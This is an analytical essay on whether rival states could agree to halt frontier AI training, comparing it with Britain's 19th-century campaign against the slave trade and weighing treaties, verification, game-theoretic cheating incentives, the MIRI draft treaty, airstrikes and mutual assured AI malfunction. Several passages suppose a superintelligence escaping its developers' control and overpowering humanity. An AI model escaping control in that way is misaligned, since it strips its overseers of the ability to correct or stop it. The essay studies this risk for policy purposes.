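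Time helps enforcement a little, because hidden chips break down and replacements would be scarce once production was under control. But the hidden chips would not become obsolete in the usual way, because nobody would be making better ones. A violator with 10,000 working chips needs under ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a country that suspects cheating cannot wait for the hardware to wear out.

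## Why rival states would join, refuse or cheat

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host country lets them. In peacetime, the Royal Navy could likewise lawfully stop a foreign merchant ship only if that ship's government had agreed to searches. For most of the navy's campaign against the slave trade, at least one important government had not agreed.

### The trade moves to other flags

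British ships carried about half of all captives before Britain banned the trade in 1807 and almost none afterwards, yet by the 1820s the trade as a whole was as large as it had been in the decade of the ban. Merchants who could no longer sail under the British flag, or the American one after 1808, could fly French, Spanish or Portuguese flags instead, as the legal scholar Jenny Martinez describes in Boston Review. British shipowners lost the profits and British planters in the Caribbean ran short of labour, while rival colonies went on buying captives.

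For a few years, war gave Britain a legal way to stop other countries' slave ships. International law allowed a country at war to search neutral ships for contraband, and British captains used this power against slavers. In 1808 one of them stopped the *Amedie*, an American ship with captives aboard. The appeal court upheld the seizure. It presumed that slave trading was illegal unless the ship's own country allowed it, and the United States no longer did. By 1815 British courts had condemned dozens of American, French, Spanish and Portuguese ships on the same grounds. When the war ended, so did the right to search, and the same courts began to reject such captures.

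In the summer of 1814, about 750,000 people in Britain, out of a population of twelve million, signed petitions against a peace treaty that let France continue its slave trade. This pressure kept ministers from dropping the issue. The Congress of Vienna only condemned the trade, so Britain began to press other governments one at a time.

### Buying treaties

Britain used a mixture of threats, moral persuasion and cash payments to get other states to restrict the slave trade, according to Martinez. Portugal agreed in 1815 to stop slaving north of the Equator. In return, Britain paid £300,000 for Portuguese ships that its navy had seized and wrote off what Portugal still owed on a £600,000 loan. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 to ban the trade north of the Equator at once and everywhere from 1820. Its king put the money towards Russian warships. The two cash payments together equalled 3.5 per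 cent of the £20 million that Parliament later gave British slave owners.

Both countries also signed agreements with Britain in 1817 that let each side's navy search the other's merchant ships, and the Netherlands followed in 1818. The British navy made nearly all the captures, but the fact that the right was mutual probably made it easier for a proud government to accept.

The treaties also set up courts to decide what happened to captured ships. Each country appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose the arbitrator who would cast the deciding vote. When the court condemned a ship, it freed the captives and auctioned the vessel, and the two governments and the capturing crew shared the proceeds. The slavers could go home for trial in their own country's criminal courts, which often had little interest in convicting them.

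Each search treaty covered only one country's flag, so when another country signed, traders moved to flags that were still safe. British captains sent London lists of suspected slave ships flying French and American flags, and the Foreign Office passed these on to the ambassadors with angry complaints. France signed a search treaty in the 1830s but insisted on trying French ships in its own courts. By the early 1860s Cuba was the only large market left, and most of the ships supplying it flew the American flag.

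Countries that signed also did not always comply. Officials in Cuba and Brazil often ignored illegal landings, and Britain had no money to withhold from Spain because it had paid in advance. Supporters of an AI treaty could avoid this mistake. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. A coalition can cut off that access if a member cheats, which makes it a better inducement than a single payment.

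### What the mixed courts achieved

Martinez calls the end of the Atlantic slave trade perhaps the greatest success in the history of human rights law, and she gives the treaties and courts much of the credit. The courts heard more than 600 cases, over 500 of them at Freetown in Sierra Leone, and freed almost 80,000 people. In the peak years, as many as one in every five or six slave ships came before them. They were the first permanent international courts, able to hear disputes that arose after they were set up, and no other followed until 1921.

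Her larger claim is that persuasion mattered more than force. Brazil acted against the slave trade after British warships entered its waters, but she argues that the warships were only the catalyst. A Brazilian leader told the legislature that his country was the last outside the system and asked, "Can we resist the torrent? I think not." After thirty years in a treaty that condemned the trade, Brazil found it hard to defend the trade to other countries or to its own abolitionists.

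Other scholars have doubts about this history. Lauren Benton, a historian of empire, argued in *Abolition and Imperial Law* (2011) that British enforcement grew from wartime prize law and imperial authority more than from any early idea of human rights. Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, questioned in a 2013 review of Martinez's book how directly modern human rights law descends from these courts.

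Her own essay contains some of the evidence against her larger claim. Other governments were slow to replace judges who died, so for long stretches the courts were international in name only. The courts freed 80,000 people, about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 2.3 million captives shipped after 1811. Some captives also died because of court procedure. In 1834 the navy took the *Maria da Gloria* to the court at Rio, which declined the case because the ship was Portuguese and not Brazilian. The ship then had to sail back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone, and 78 of the roughly 400 captives died on the way.

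The courts show that suspicious governments will let a joint body decide a narrow question of fact, such as whether a ship was a slaver, and will accept losing most cases. Whether a data centre exceeded its training limit is a similar kind of question. But Spain and Portugal were much weaker than Britain, and neither the United States nor China is much weaker than the other.

### Why the United States held out until 1862

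The United States had banned the slave trade and said it wanted others to do the same, but it refused to let British officers search its ships. Before the War of 1812, the Royal Navy had boarded American vessels to seize sailors for its own crews, and Americans had not forgotten it. In 1822 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, told the British minister that a peacetime right of search would be worse than the slave trade because it would be "making slaves of ourselves".

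Two years later the governments agreed on a search treaty, but the Senate removed American coastal waters from it and Britain rejected the amended version. In 1842 the United States promised to keep its own squadron off Africa instead. Between 1837 and 1862 American courts received 103 captured slave ships, about four a year.

The Civil War changed the politics, because Southern senators had left Congress and Abraham Lincoln's government wanted British goodwill. In 1862 it signed a treaty with Britain that allowed mutual search of ships and set up mixed courts, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Henry Brougham, who had worked against the trade since before 1807, reportedly called this the most important development in the whole campaign. The trade to Cuba ended about five years later, partly because Cuban officials had at last begun to enforce the law.

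The United States and China could copy American policy before 1862 by each passing a law, policing their own companies and keeping the other's inspectors out. This would be much easier to negotiate than inspection. But the record of the American squadron suggests that it would work only as well as each government wanted it to, and neither would have a good way to check how well the other was enforcing its law.

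### The race argument

The usual American objection to a halt is that China would carry on and win. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The country that first builds very advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage over all others.
2. China is close enough behind to get there first if the United States stops.
3. China would refuse to stop, or would agree and then cheat without anyone finding out in time.
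4. Whoever builds this AI will be able to control it.
5. A Chinese victory would be worse than the risks of racing.

Trump stated the premise about a lasting advantage at a press conference in November 2026, saying "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

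The conclusion depends on all five premises. The premise about cheating matters most for a joint halt. Without it, the argument shows only that the United States should not stop alone, and most supporters of a halt agree with that. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed, so if it gives Washington a good reason to race, it probably gives Beijing one too.

Scher and colleagues mainly reject the premise that the winner of the race would control a superintelligence. They think nobody knows how to align one with human interests, so the winning country would lose control along with everyone else. A supporter of racing can answer that some risk is acceptable and that American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones. That answer is weaker if the pressure of the race makes companies careless.

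### What stopping alone would buy

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This is close to the six months that the MIRI drafters expect a pause by the United States alone to gain. Bessent was talking about chips when he said that China is "probably many years behind". China can be far behind in making chips but much closer in models, because its developers can use chips they have already bought and learn from American work.

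The delay to superintelligence from a unilateral American pause would depend on both the lag and how fast Chinese companies advanced once they had nobody ahead of them to copy. A Chinese company would reach today's American frontier after about seven months. If it then advanced at the American pace, the pause would delay superintelligence by only those seven months. If it advanced at half that pace, AI that American companies would have built in two years would take four years and seven months, a delay of two years and seven months.

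Nobody knows which of these is closer. China's shortage of advanced chips points to the slower pace. But an American pause could lead Beijing to spend more, and engineers and investors might move to countries that still allowed the work, as slave traders switched to other countries' flags. In November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants to keep the investment at home, but a government that halted training would need much the same rule to stop companies from moving the work overseas.

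Adding China to the halt would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced the ban elsewhere. They think the United States and China together could bring in nearly everyone else through their influence and, where necessary, sanctions. Britain had to work mostly alone to end other countries' slave trading, which required only ships and money.

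### When both sides expect to lose

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside because countries may end up racing in both. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and higher is better.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: we stop | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: we continue | 5 | 1 |
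| Assurance game: we stop | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game: we continue | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better to continue whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. In the assurance game, a country still does better to continue if its rival continues, but it prefers stopping together to winning the race, so it races only because it fears that its rival will.

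The race argument treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Its critics reply that if everyone expects to lose from superintelligence, governments are in an assurance game, where convincing each other that they have stopped matters more than punishing cheating. Scher and colleagues say that developers who worry about catastrophe but race anyway face a collective action problem, and they make assurance between the parties a main aim of their treaty.

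Even then, a government has to be fairly confident before it stops. Call the payoffs R when both stop, T when it continues alone, P when both continue and S when it stops alone. If p is the chance that its rival will really stop, the government should stop too when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the numbers in the table, p has to exceed 50 per cent. If stopping alone would be a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, p has to exceed 90 per cent. Two governments that sincerely wanted a halt could therefore fail to reach one.

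The reply also depends on what leaders believe. If winning is worth W when the AI stays under control, but there is a chance c that it escapes and causes a loss of L, then continuing alone is worth (1 − c) × W − c × L. The game becomes an assurance game only if this is less than R, the value of a joint halt. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. With c at 10 per cent, W = 5 and R = 3, L has to be greater than 15. If W is 50, L has to be greater than 420, or 140 times the value of a joint halt. A leader who takes the extinction of their own country seriously might well put the loss that high, but one who thinks the 10 per cent is invented will not. Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears.

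A treaty needs both sides to fear superintelligence. If only Beijing did, Washington would still be tempted to continue development after Beijing had stopped, and Beijing would know this. Scientists and incidents that convince both governments of the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection.

### When cheating pays

A treaty lasts for years, so a country that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose that two countries check on each other once every period, and that the agreement ends for good if either detects cheating. A country gets R in each period while both comply and P in each period after the agreement ends. If it cheats while the other complies, it gets T in that period, and the other detects the cheating with probability q. A government values a gain in the next period at d times the same gain now, where d is between 0 and 1.

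A country that cheats once gains T − R immediately. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later period, and those periods together have a weight of d / (1 − d). Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × (R − P) × d / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

In the table below, R is 3 throughout.

| T (cheating) | P (breakdown) | d (weight on future) | Lowest q that deters |
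|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 94% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.9 | No q is enough |
| 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 24% |
| 50 | −20 | 0.9 | 23% |

When cheating brings only a modest gain, fairly poor inspection is enough to deter it. Once T passes 21, even certain detection fails to deter cheating at d = 0.9, because a country that cheats keeps what it gained before the others reacted. Patience makes deterrence much easier, although a president with two years left in office may not be patient enough. Fear of the race also helps deter cheating. If a breakdown would be a catastrophe (P = −20), a 23 per cent chance of detection is enough even when cheating is very tempting.

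The formula is still too kind to a treaty on superintelligence, because it assumes that the others can retaliate in the next period. A country with a decisive advantage, one large enough to overpower every rival, would not have to worry about that. Suppose instead that a successful cheat gets 50 in every period from then on, and a country whose project the others discover and stop gets P. If s is the chance of finishing undiscovered, and the time spent on the project is short enough to ignore, compliance pays when

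s × 50 + (1 − s) × P ≤ R

With P = 1 and R = 3, a project's chance of success, s, has to be below about 4 per cent. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent each month, a year-long project has a 28 per cent chance of success, which is far too high. To make s low enough, the monthly chance of discovery has to be about 23 per cent for a year-long project and about 66 per cent for a three-month project.

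So the time a secret project would take matters a lot. Removing chips that can train frontier models, as the hardwired pause would, deters cheating by adding months of building that other countries could notice. Better algorithms weaken that deterrent by shortening the project. The calculation also assumes that other countries can stop the project once they find it. If discovery only ends the treaty, the cheating state can finish the project openly.

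These payoffs are invented, and no government could work out the real ones, but the result does not depend much on the exact numbers. A treaty is fairly easy to sustain if states see advanced AI as an economic advantage that rivals can later match. If one side expects AI to give it permanent dominance and thinks it can control the AI, ordinary penalties do very little to deter it.

### A council of two and a way out

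The MIRI draft treaty gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Other powerful countries could join later, but the council is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The two governments would also gather their own evidence, since neither would trust a shared inspectorate alone.

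A two-member council can deadlock whenever one member accuses the other. The slave trade courts broke such deadlocks by drawing lots, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting chance decide whether its own laboratory had broken the treaty. Each would probably have to act on its own judgement, so the agreement would hold only while both preferred it to racing to develop AI.

The United States and China might also each think the other had got the better deal. The plan's drafters list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, while Chinese officials could fear that a halt would keep their country in second place. Many French politicians had a similar suspicion in 1814, when Britain asked France to stop importing enslaved people. Britain's own colonies already held hundreds of thousands of them.

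A government will join more readily if it knows how the agreement can end. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none stated the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Their exit terms mostly cover a single country leaving. An AI limit needs conditions for ending the whole agreement because its supporters expect to lift it one day. Those conditions need careful wording, because companies with money at stake will try to meet the letter of them without making AI safer.

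Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they reflect the real danger, how much sovereignty they leave to members, how easily members can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether development has become safe, and it lets companies prepare to restart. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by its decision. Finke recommends an agreement that runs for a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to specify the safety conditions for what follows. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

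It suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty bought enough chips to catch up, members would need to be able to leave before it finished building. That is a sensible basis for the number, but it works less well for a member that wants to leave in order to race. Such a country may already have large data centres serving existing models, so it could begin training on the day its notice expired. A longer notice period would give the others more warning, but it would also give a country that felt threatened more reason to cheat instead of leaving openly.

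Some members left the slave trade treaties. France withdrew its consent to mutual search in 1845 after years of public anger about British boarding parties, although it agreed to patrol the African coast with its own cruisers. In the same decade, Brazil refused to renew its treaty with Britain, and Britain responded by seizing Brazilian ships without a treaty.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

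The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended with the change of American administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable.

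Xi visited Washington in late September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which match closely, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would tell the other.

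On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would help prepare for a treaty, since a limit based on dangerous abilities needs tests that both sides trust.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese readout, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. Bessent said the next day that the two men had agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation. That goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA, no written statement from the meeting included it. More than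 a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent and Xi seem to mean different things by "human control". Bessent was talking about who orders an attack, while Xi's phrase covers the technology as a whole and could in principle justify limits on training. China has not proposed any such limit in its accounts of these meetings.

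Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because it "may be too super". He gave no details or timetable. The announcement was still a change, because he had promised to oppose any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. By the end of November, the two governments had not announced a slowdown, a limit on training or any form of inspection.

On AI, rival states have so far reached roughly the stage of the Congress of Vienna in 1815, when the powers condemned the slave trade but set no date for ending it and no means of enforcement. Martinez thinks such declarations matter because they make later refusals harder to defend. The Vienna declaration worked slowly, since the last important treaty allowing searches of suspected slave ships came 47 years later.

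The incident channel could be of some use sooner. Under a treaty, an unexplained power surge or a missing shipment of chips might look like cheating, and a quick explanation could keep one side from abandoning the agreement by mistake. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks on AI, said the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. An explanation over the telephone would therefore persuade the other side only if they could check it.

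The United States and China are still fighting over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China objected and threatened countermeasures. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. The controls may protect the American lead for now, but if they help push China into making everything itself, the United States will have less to withhold when it wants China to accept a limit.

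## Using force against states that refuse

In the late 1830s Portugal still refused to let the Royal Navy search Portuguese ships south of the Equator, where most captives bound for Brazil began their voyage. Slavers of many nationalities therefore sailed with Portuguese papers. The navy was strong enough to stop them without Portugal's permission, but a British judge had ruled twenty years earlier that the navy had no right to do so.

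### *Le Louis* and the Acts that overrode it

In 1816 a British vessel captured the French slaver *Le Louis* off West Africa after a fight. A court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, the owners appealed, and in December 1817 Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, ruled for the owners. He held that all states have an equal right to use the sea in peacetime, so no navy may stop another country's ship unless that country consents or the ship is engaged in piracy. The slave trade was not piracy under international law, since many governments had until recently allowed it. Scott approved of ending the trade, but not by "trampling on the independence of other states".

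Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, lost patience with Portugal at the end of the 1830s. He ordered the navy to seize Portuguese ships that carried captives or slaving equipment, then realised that without a treaty the owners could sue his officers. In 1839 he asked Parliament to protect the officers, but the Lords at first refused. The Duke of Wellington cited *Le Louis* and warned that provoking other naval powers risked "universal war", according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the British campaign against the Brazilian trade. Parliament later passed the measure, which let ordinary British admiralty courts condemn Portuguese slavers without using the mixed courts.

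The Act protected British officers in British courts but could not change what Britain owed Portugal under international law. It still worked, in that Portugal signed a full search treaty in 1842 and agreed to treat slave trading as piracy. Britain then dropped the Act's provisions against Portugal.

Some officers also attacked the trade on land. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman blockaded Gallinas, a slaving centre in West Africa, freed about 800 people and destroyed eight of the compounds where dealers held captives. Between 1839 and 1842 the patrols cut the trade to Brazil considerably. Then the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids, and a slave trader sued Denman for his lost property. Denman won, but the case took six years, and other officers became more careful.

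The new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, told the Admiralty that even a great good "should not be attained otherwise than by lawful means". By 1845 Brazil's treaty consent to British searches was running out, and he needed another legal basis for action. He used an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had accepted, as a condition of British recognition of its independence, that slave trading by its subjects would count as piracy. Any navy may seize pirates, so the treaty gave Britain grounds to seize Brazilian slavers, and the Aberdeen Act of 1845 required British courts to try those captured.

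Critics in the Commons replied that Brazil's legislature had never made slave trading piracy and that its ministers could not create a crime by signing a treaty. Aberdeen had been confident that the government's lawyers would give him "such an opinion as we desire". They gave it, but after the Act passed they indicated they were no longer sure the Act was valid.

### Brazil before and after 1850

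Brazil had already banned the trade in 1831. The law declared newly landed captives free and set penalties for buyers as well as traders, but officials and juries rarely applied it. Brazilians still describe something done only for show as "for the English to see", a phrase that people often trace to this law.

The historian Leslie Bethell, in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade* (1970), used British Foreign Office estimates of yearly arrivals. Rounded, they are:

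| Year | Captives landed in Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1845 | 19,500 |
| 1846 | 50,300 |
| 1847 | 56,200 |
| 1848 | 60,000 |
| 1849 | 54,000 |
| 1850 | 23,000 |
| 1851 | 3,300 |
| 1852 | 700 |

The figures are rough because British officials were guessing at the size of an illegal business, but nobody disputes the collapse. Before it, the Aberdeen Act had let Britain seize Brazilian ships on the open sea, but this was not enough to stop the trade. Arrivals more than doubled in the year after the Act, partly because Britain had cut its duties on slave-grown sugar.

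Palmerston, back in office, intensified the campaign in 1849. The end of a blockade at Buenos Aires had freed some warships, and a well-placed informant in Brazil supplied accurate information about slavers. By June 1850 British crews were entering Brazilian harbours and raiding on land. At Paranaguá a Brazilian fort and a British warship exchanged fire. On 8 July most members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies wanted to resist. Three days later the Council of State, chaired by the emperor, started the process of abolition.

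The resulting law, passed on 4 September 1850, was named after the justice minister, Eusébio de Queirós. It made importing captives piracy, allowed officials to seize ships equipped for the trade even if they carried no captives, and moved traders' trials from local juries, which had tended to acquit them, to naval judges. Planters who bought captives still answered to the ordinary courts, where they had little to fear. That was unjust, but it made the law easier to enforce, because the government could act against the traders, many of them Portuguese, without also fighting the planters, who were its supporters. By 1853 the trade had virtually ended.

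### British guns or Brazilian politics

British pressure produced Brazil's law of 1831 against the slave trade, but the law failed. The seizures that began in 1839 cut the trade for only a few years, and Brazil's own politics had changed by 1850. The historian Niall Ferguson has written that when the British wanted Brazil to abolish the trade "they simply sent a gunboat", which *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* calls deeply misleading.

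By the late 1840s the Brazilian state was much stronger. In the 1830s it had faced a series of violent provincial revolts and could hardly have policed its beaches even if its leaders had wanted to, but now a Conservative government controlled the country. Its supporters were planters and merchants, and it publicly defended slavery, so it was an unlikely opponent of the slave trade. But many planters were deep in debt to the Portuguese slave traders, and without the trade they could still buy enslaved people from other parts of Brazil.

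Members of the Council of State also expected a conflict with Britain to paralyse commerce and government revenue, and they worried that enslaved people would take the chance to revolt. They foresaw a war with Argentina and did not want Britain as a second enemy. The historian Jeffrey Needell concludes that the Conservatives "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". He thinks a Liberal government facing the same warships would have protested but failed to act, leading to political chaos and fighting.

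Britain's position was weaker than it looked. In 1850 the Commons rejected William Hutt's proposal to end the patrols by 232 votes to 154, but only after Palmerston and the prime minister had threatened to resign. The clash at Paranaguá alarmed British naval officers, and British policy afterwards involved some bluff. If Brazil had resisted for another year or two, Parliament might have given up first.

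The three days between 8 and 11 July are strong evidence that British force determined when Brazil acted. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, Gwee and Tan credit the Aberdeen Act with helping to bring about the 1850 law. But keeping the trade closed depended on a government in Rio that could enforce its own law. A coalition that bombed a data centre would likewise depend on someone in the country to stop anyone rebuilding it.

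### Lagos and the charge of empire

In Lagos, a major slaving port in what is now Nigeria, Britain overthrew King Kosoko after he refused to sign a treaty against the slave trade. British forces attacked in late 1851, drove him out and installed Akitoye, the rival he had overthrown, who signed. Missionaries had pressed for the attack, and merchants hoped to expand the trade in palm oil. The new arrangement did not last, and Britain intervened again in 1853 and annexed the town in 1861.

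Critics of the campaign see cases like this as its real legacy. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021), a chapter in a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the fight against the slave trade created the idea that states could enforce a shared moral rule by military means. The book's next part traces how humanitarian intervention became an imperial and colonial practice. European governments later cited the suppression of slavery as a reason to divide up Africa. In Lagos, enslaved people did much of the work of producing and moving the palm oil that replaced captives as the main export.

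British governments of the period generally tried to avoid new colonies, and Britain annexed Lagos after lesser interventions had failed, so the annexation does not show that Britain attacked Lagos in order to own it. This history is a problem for supporters of an AI ban who promise that force would be brief and limited. They could make that promise sincerely and still break it, because a coalition that destroyed a country's data centre might next want permanent inspectors there, and then a government willing to admit them.

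### From sanctions to airstrikes

In March 2023, Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for using force to halt AI development, in TIME magazine. He called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

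He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put it more cautiously in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They predict that most governments would join a ban if they understood the danger, because nobody wants to die. They expect that a leader who was not convinced would still hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers acting together. They accept that force may be necessary against a state that presses ahead, and even war if that state escalates.

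The MIRI draft treaty sets out a procedure for this. A government that suspects another member of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days, and then ask the Executive Council for a ruling. The council can order more monitoring, make a member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to military attack. The main steps and the most obvious limit of each are listed below.

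| Step | Intended effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans | Make the project costly and isolate the government | Slow, and a determined government may accept the cost |
| Export controls | Deny the country new chips and the machines to make them | Do not remove chips it already has |
| Cyberattack | Corrupt a training run or damage equipment | Developers can repair the damage and restart |
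| Seizing chips | Take the hardware away | Requires reaching it, at sea or on foreign soil |
| Military strike | Destroy the chips or the building | The target may retaliate |

Scher and colleagues want the peaceful steps tried first, except in an emergency. Their draft bars members from using an attack to take territory or change a regime. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

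But any member could attack on what it considered credible evidence, without asking the council first. The promise not to retaliate would also bind the United States and China, and it is hard to believe that either would accept the other bombing a laboratory on its soil as the treaty working normally. The drafters say they spelled out the threat because deterrence works better when everyone understands it. That is a good reason to be explicit with small states, but the clause would probably have little effect between the two leading members.

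### The law on force since 1945

Governments today face a stricter rule than the one Scott applied in 1817. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to protect international peace. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but very few to a danger that may be years away.

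The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone so quickly and on such a scale that states may have to defend themselves before they are attacked. The practical argument is reasonable, since nobody could defend themselves after losing to a superintelligence. The legal argument is weak, because training a model is not an armed attack. The draft stretches the definition of self-defence to cover stopping AI development, much as Aberdeen stretched the definition of piracy to cover slave trading.

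A treaty cannot by itself make it lawful to attack a country that has not signed it. The treaty does not bind that country, and the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. Members could agree not to complain about such an attack, but it would still be unlawful.

The UN Security Council could authorise force against a state that refused to halt AI development. Its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, each have a veto. They could authorise the shutdown of a data centre in a small country if all five agreed and four of the other ten members voted with them. But a veto would block action against a data centre that belonged to one of the five or to a country that one of them protected. Legal force is therefore available mainly against the states that a united coalition could most easily pressure in other ways.

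Milder measures raise fewer legal problems. A state can usually stop selling chips to another without anyone's permission. The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many lawyers would treat a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about one that only ruins a training run.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Even without a treaty, states might threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

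Suppose China sees an American company close to superintelligence. If the company keeps control of it, the United States may be able to dominate China. If the company loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, China has a reason to wreck the project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattack and finally by bombing. American leaders know this and hold back, and China holds back because it fears the same from the United States. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests something like this may be the default, but it would be stable only if each side could see the other's work and damage it.

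The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, the attack comes before the rival has finished its weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. They expect it to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification.

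MAIM would stop short of a full halt. It would threaten only projects that could upset the balance of power and allow ordinary AI development to continue. But it doesn't require a majority in Congress or a treaty with China. Whether it would work depends on several assumptions, all of which critics have disputed.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. They argue that China has been only months behind the United States and could steal American models, and that a country with protected nuclear forces could still deter an enemy with better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become huge once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. Michael Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress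 to come in many small and uneven steps, none of which would justify a war. If he is right, the threat of force is mostly unnecessary, but if AI research accelerates suddenly, giving up the threat would remove the only thing that might have stopped it.

Deterrence by force depends on each side being able to see when to act. A country counting a rival's chips could mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly. It could also miss progress that came from a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed relatively little hardware. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to do so.

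Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks about which projects are unacceptable. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack a forbidden project, but without inspections it may not know that the project exists. It could threaten something else, such as a rival's power stations, but that would be much closer to ordinary war.

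One objection to deterrence is that there is no clear line to defend. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond, and that companies will approach it gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone agrees that cutting off a country's electricity is hostile, whereas training a model is still a normal business activity.

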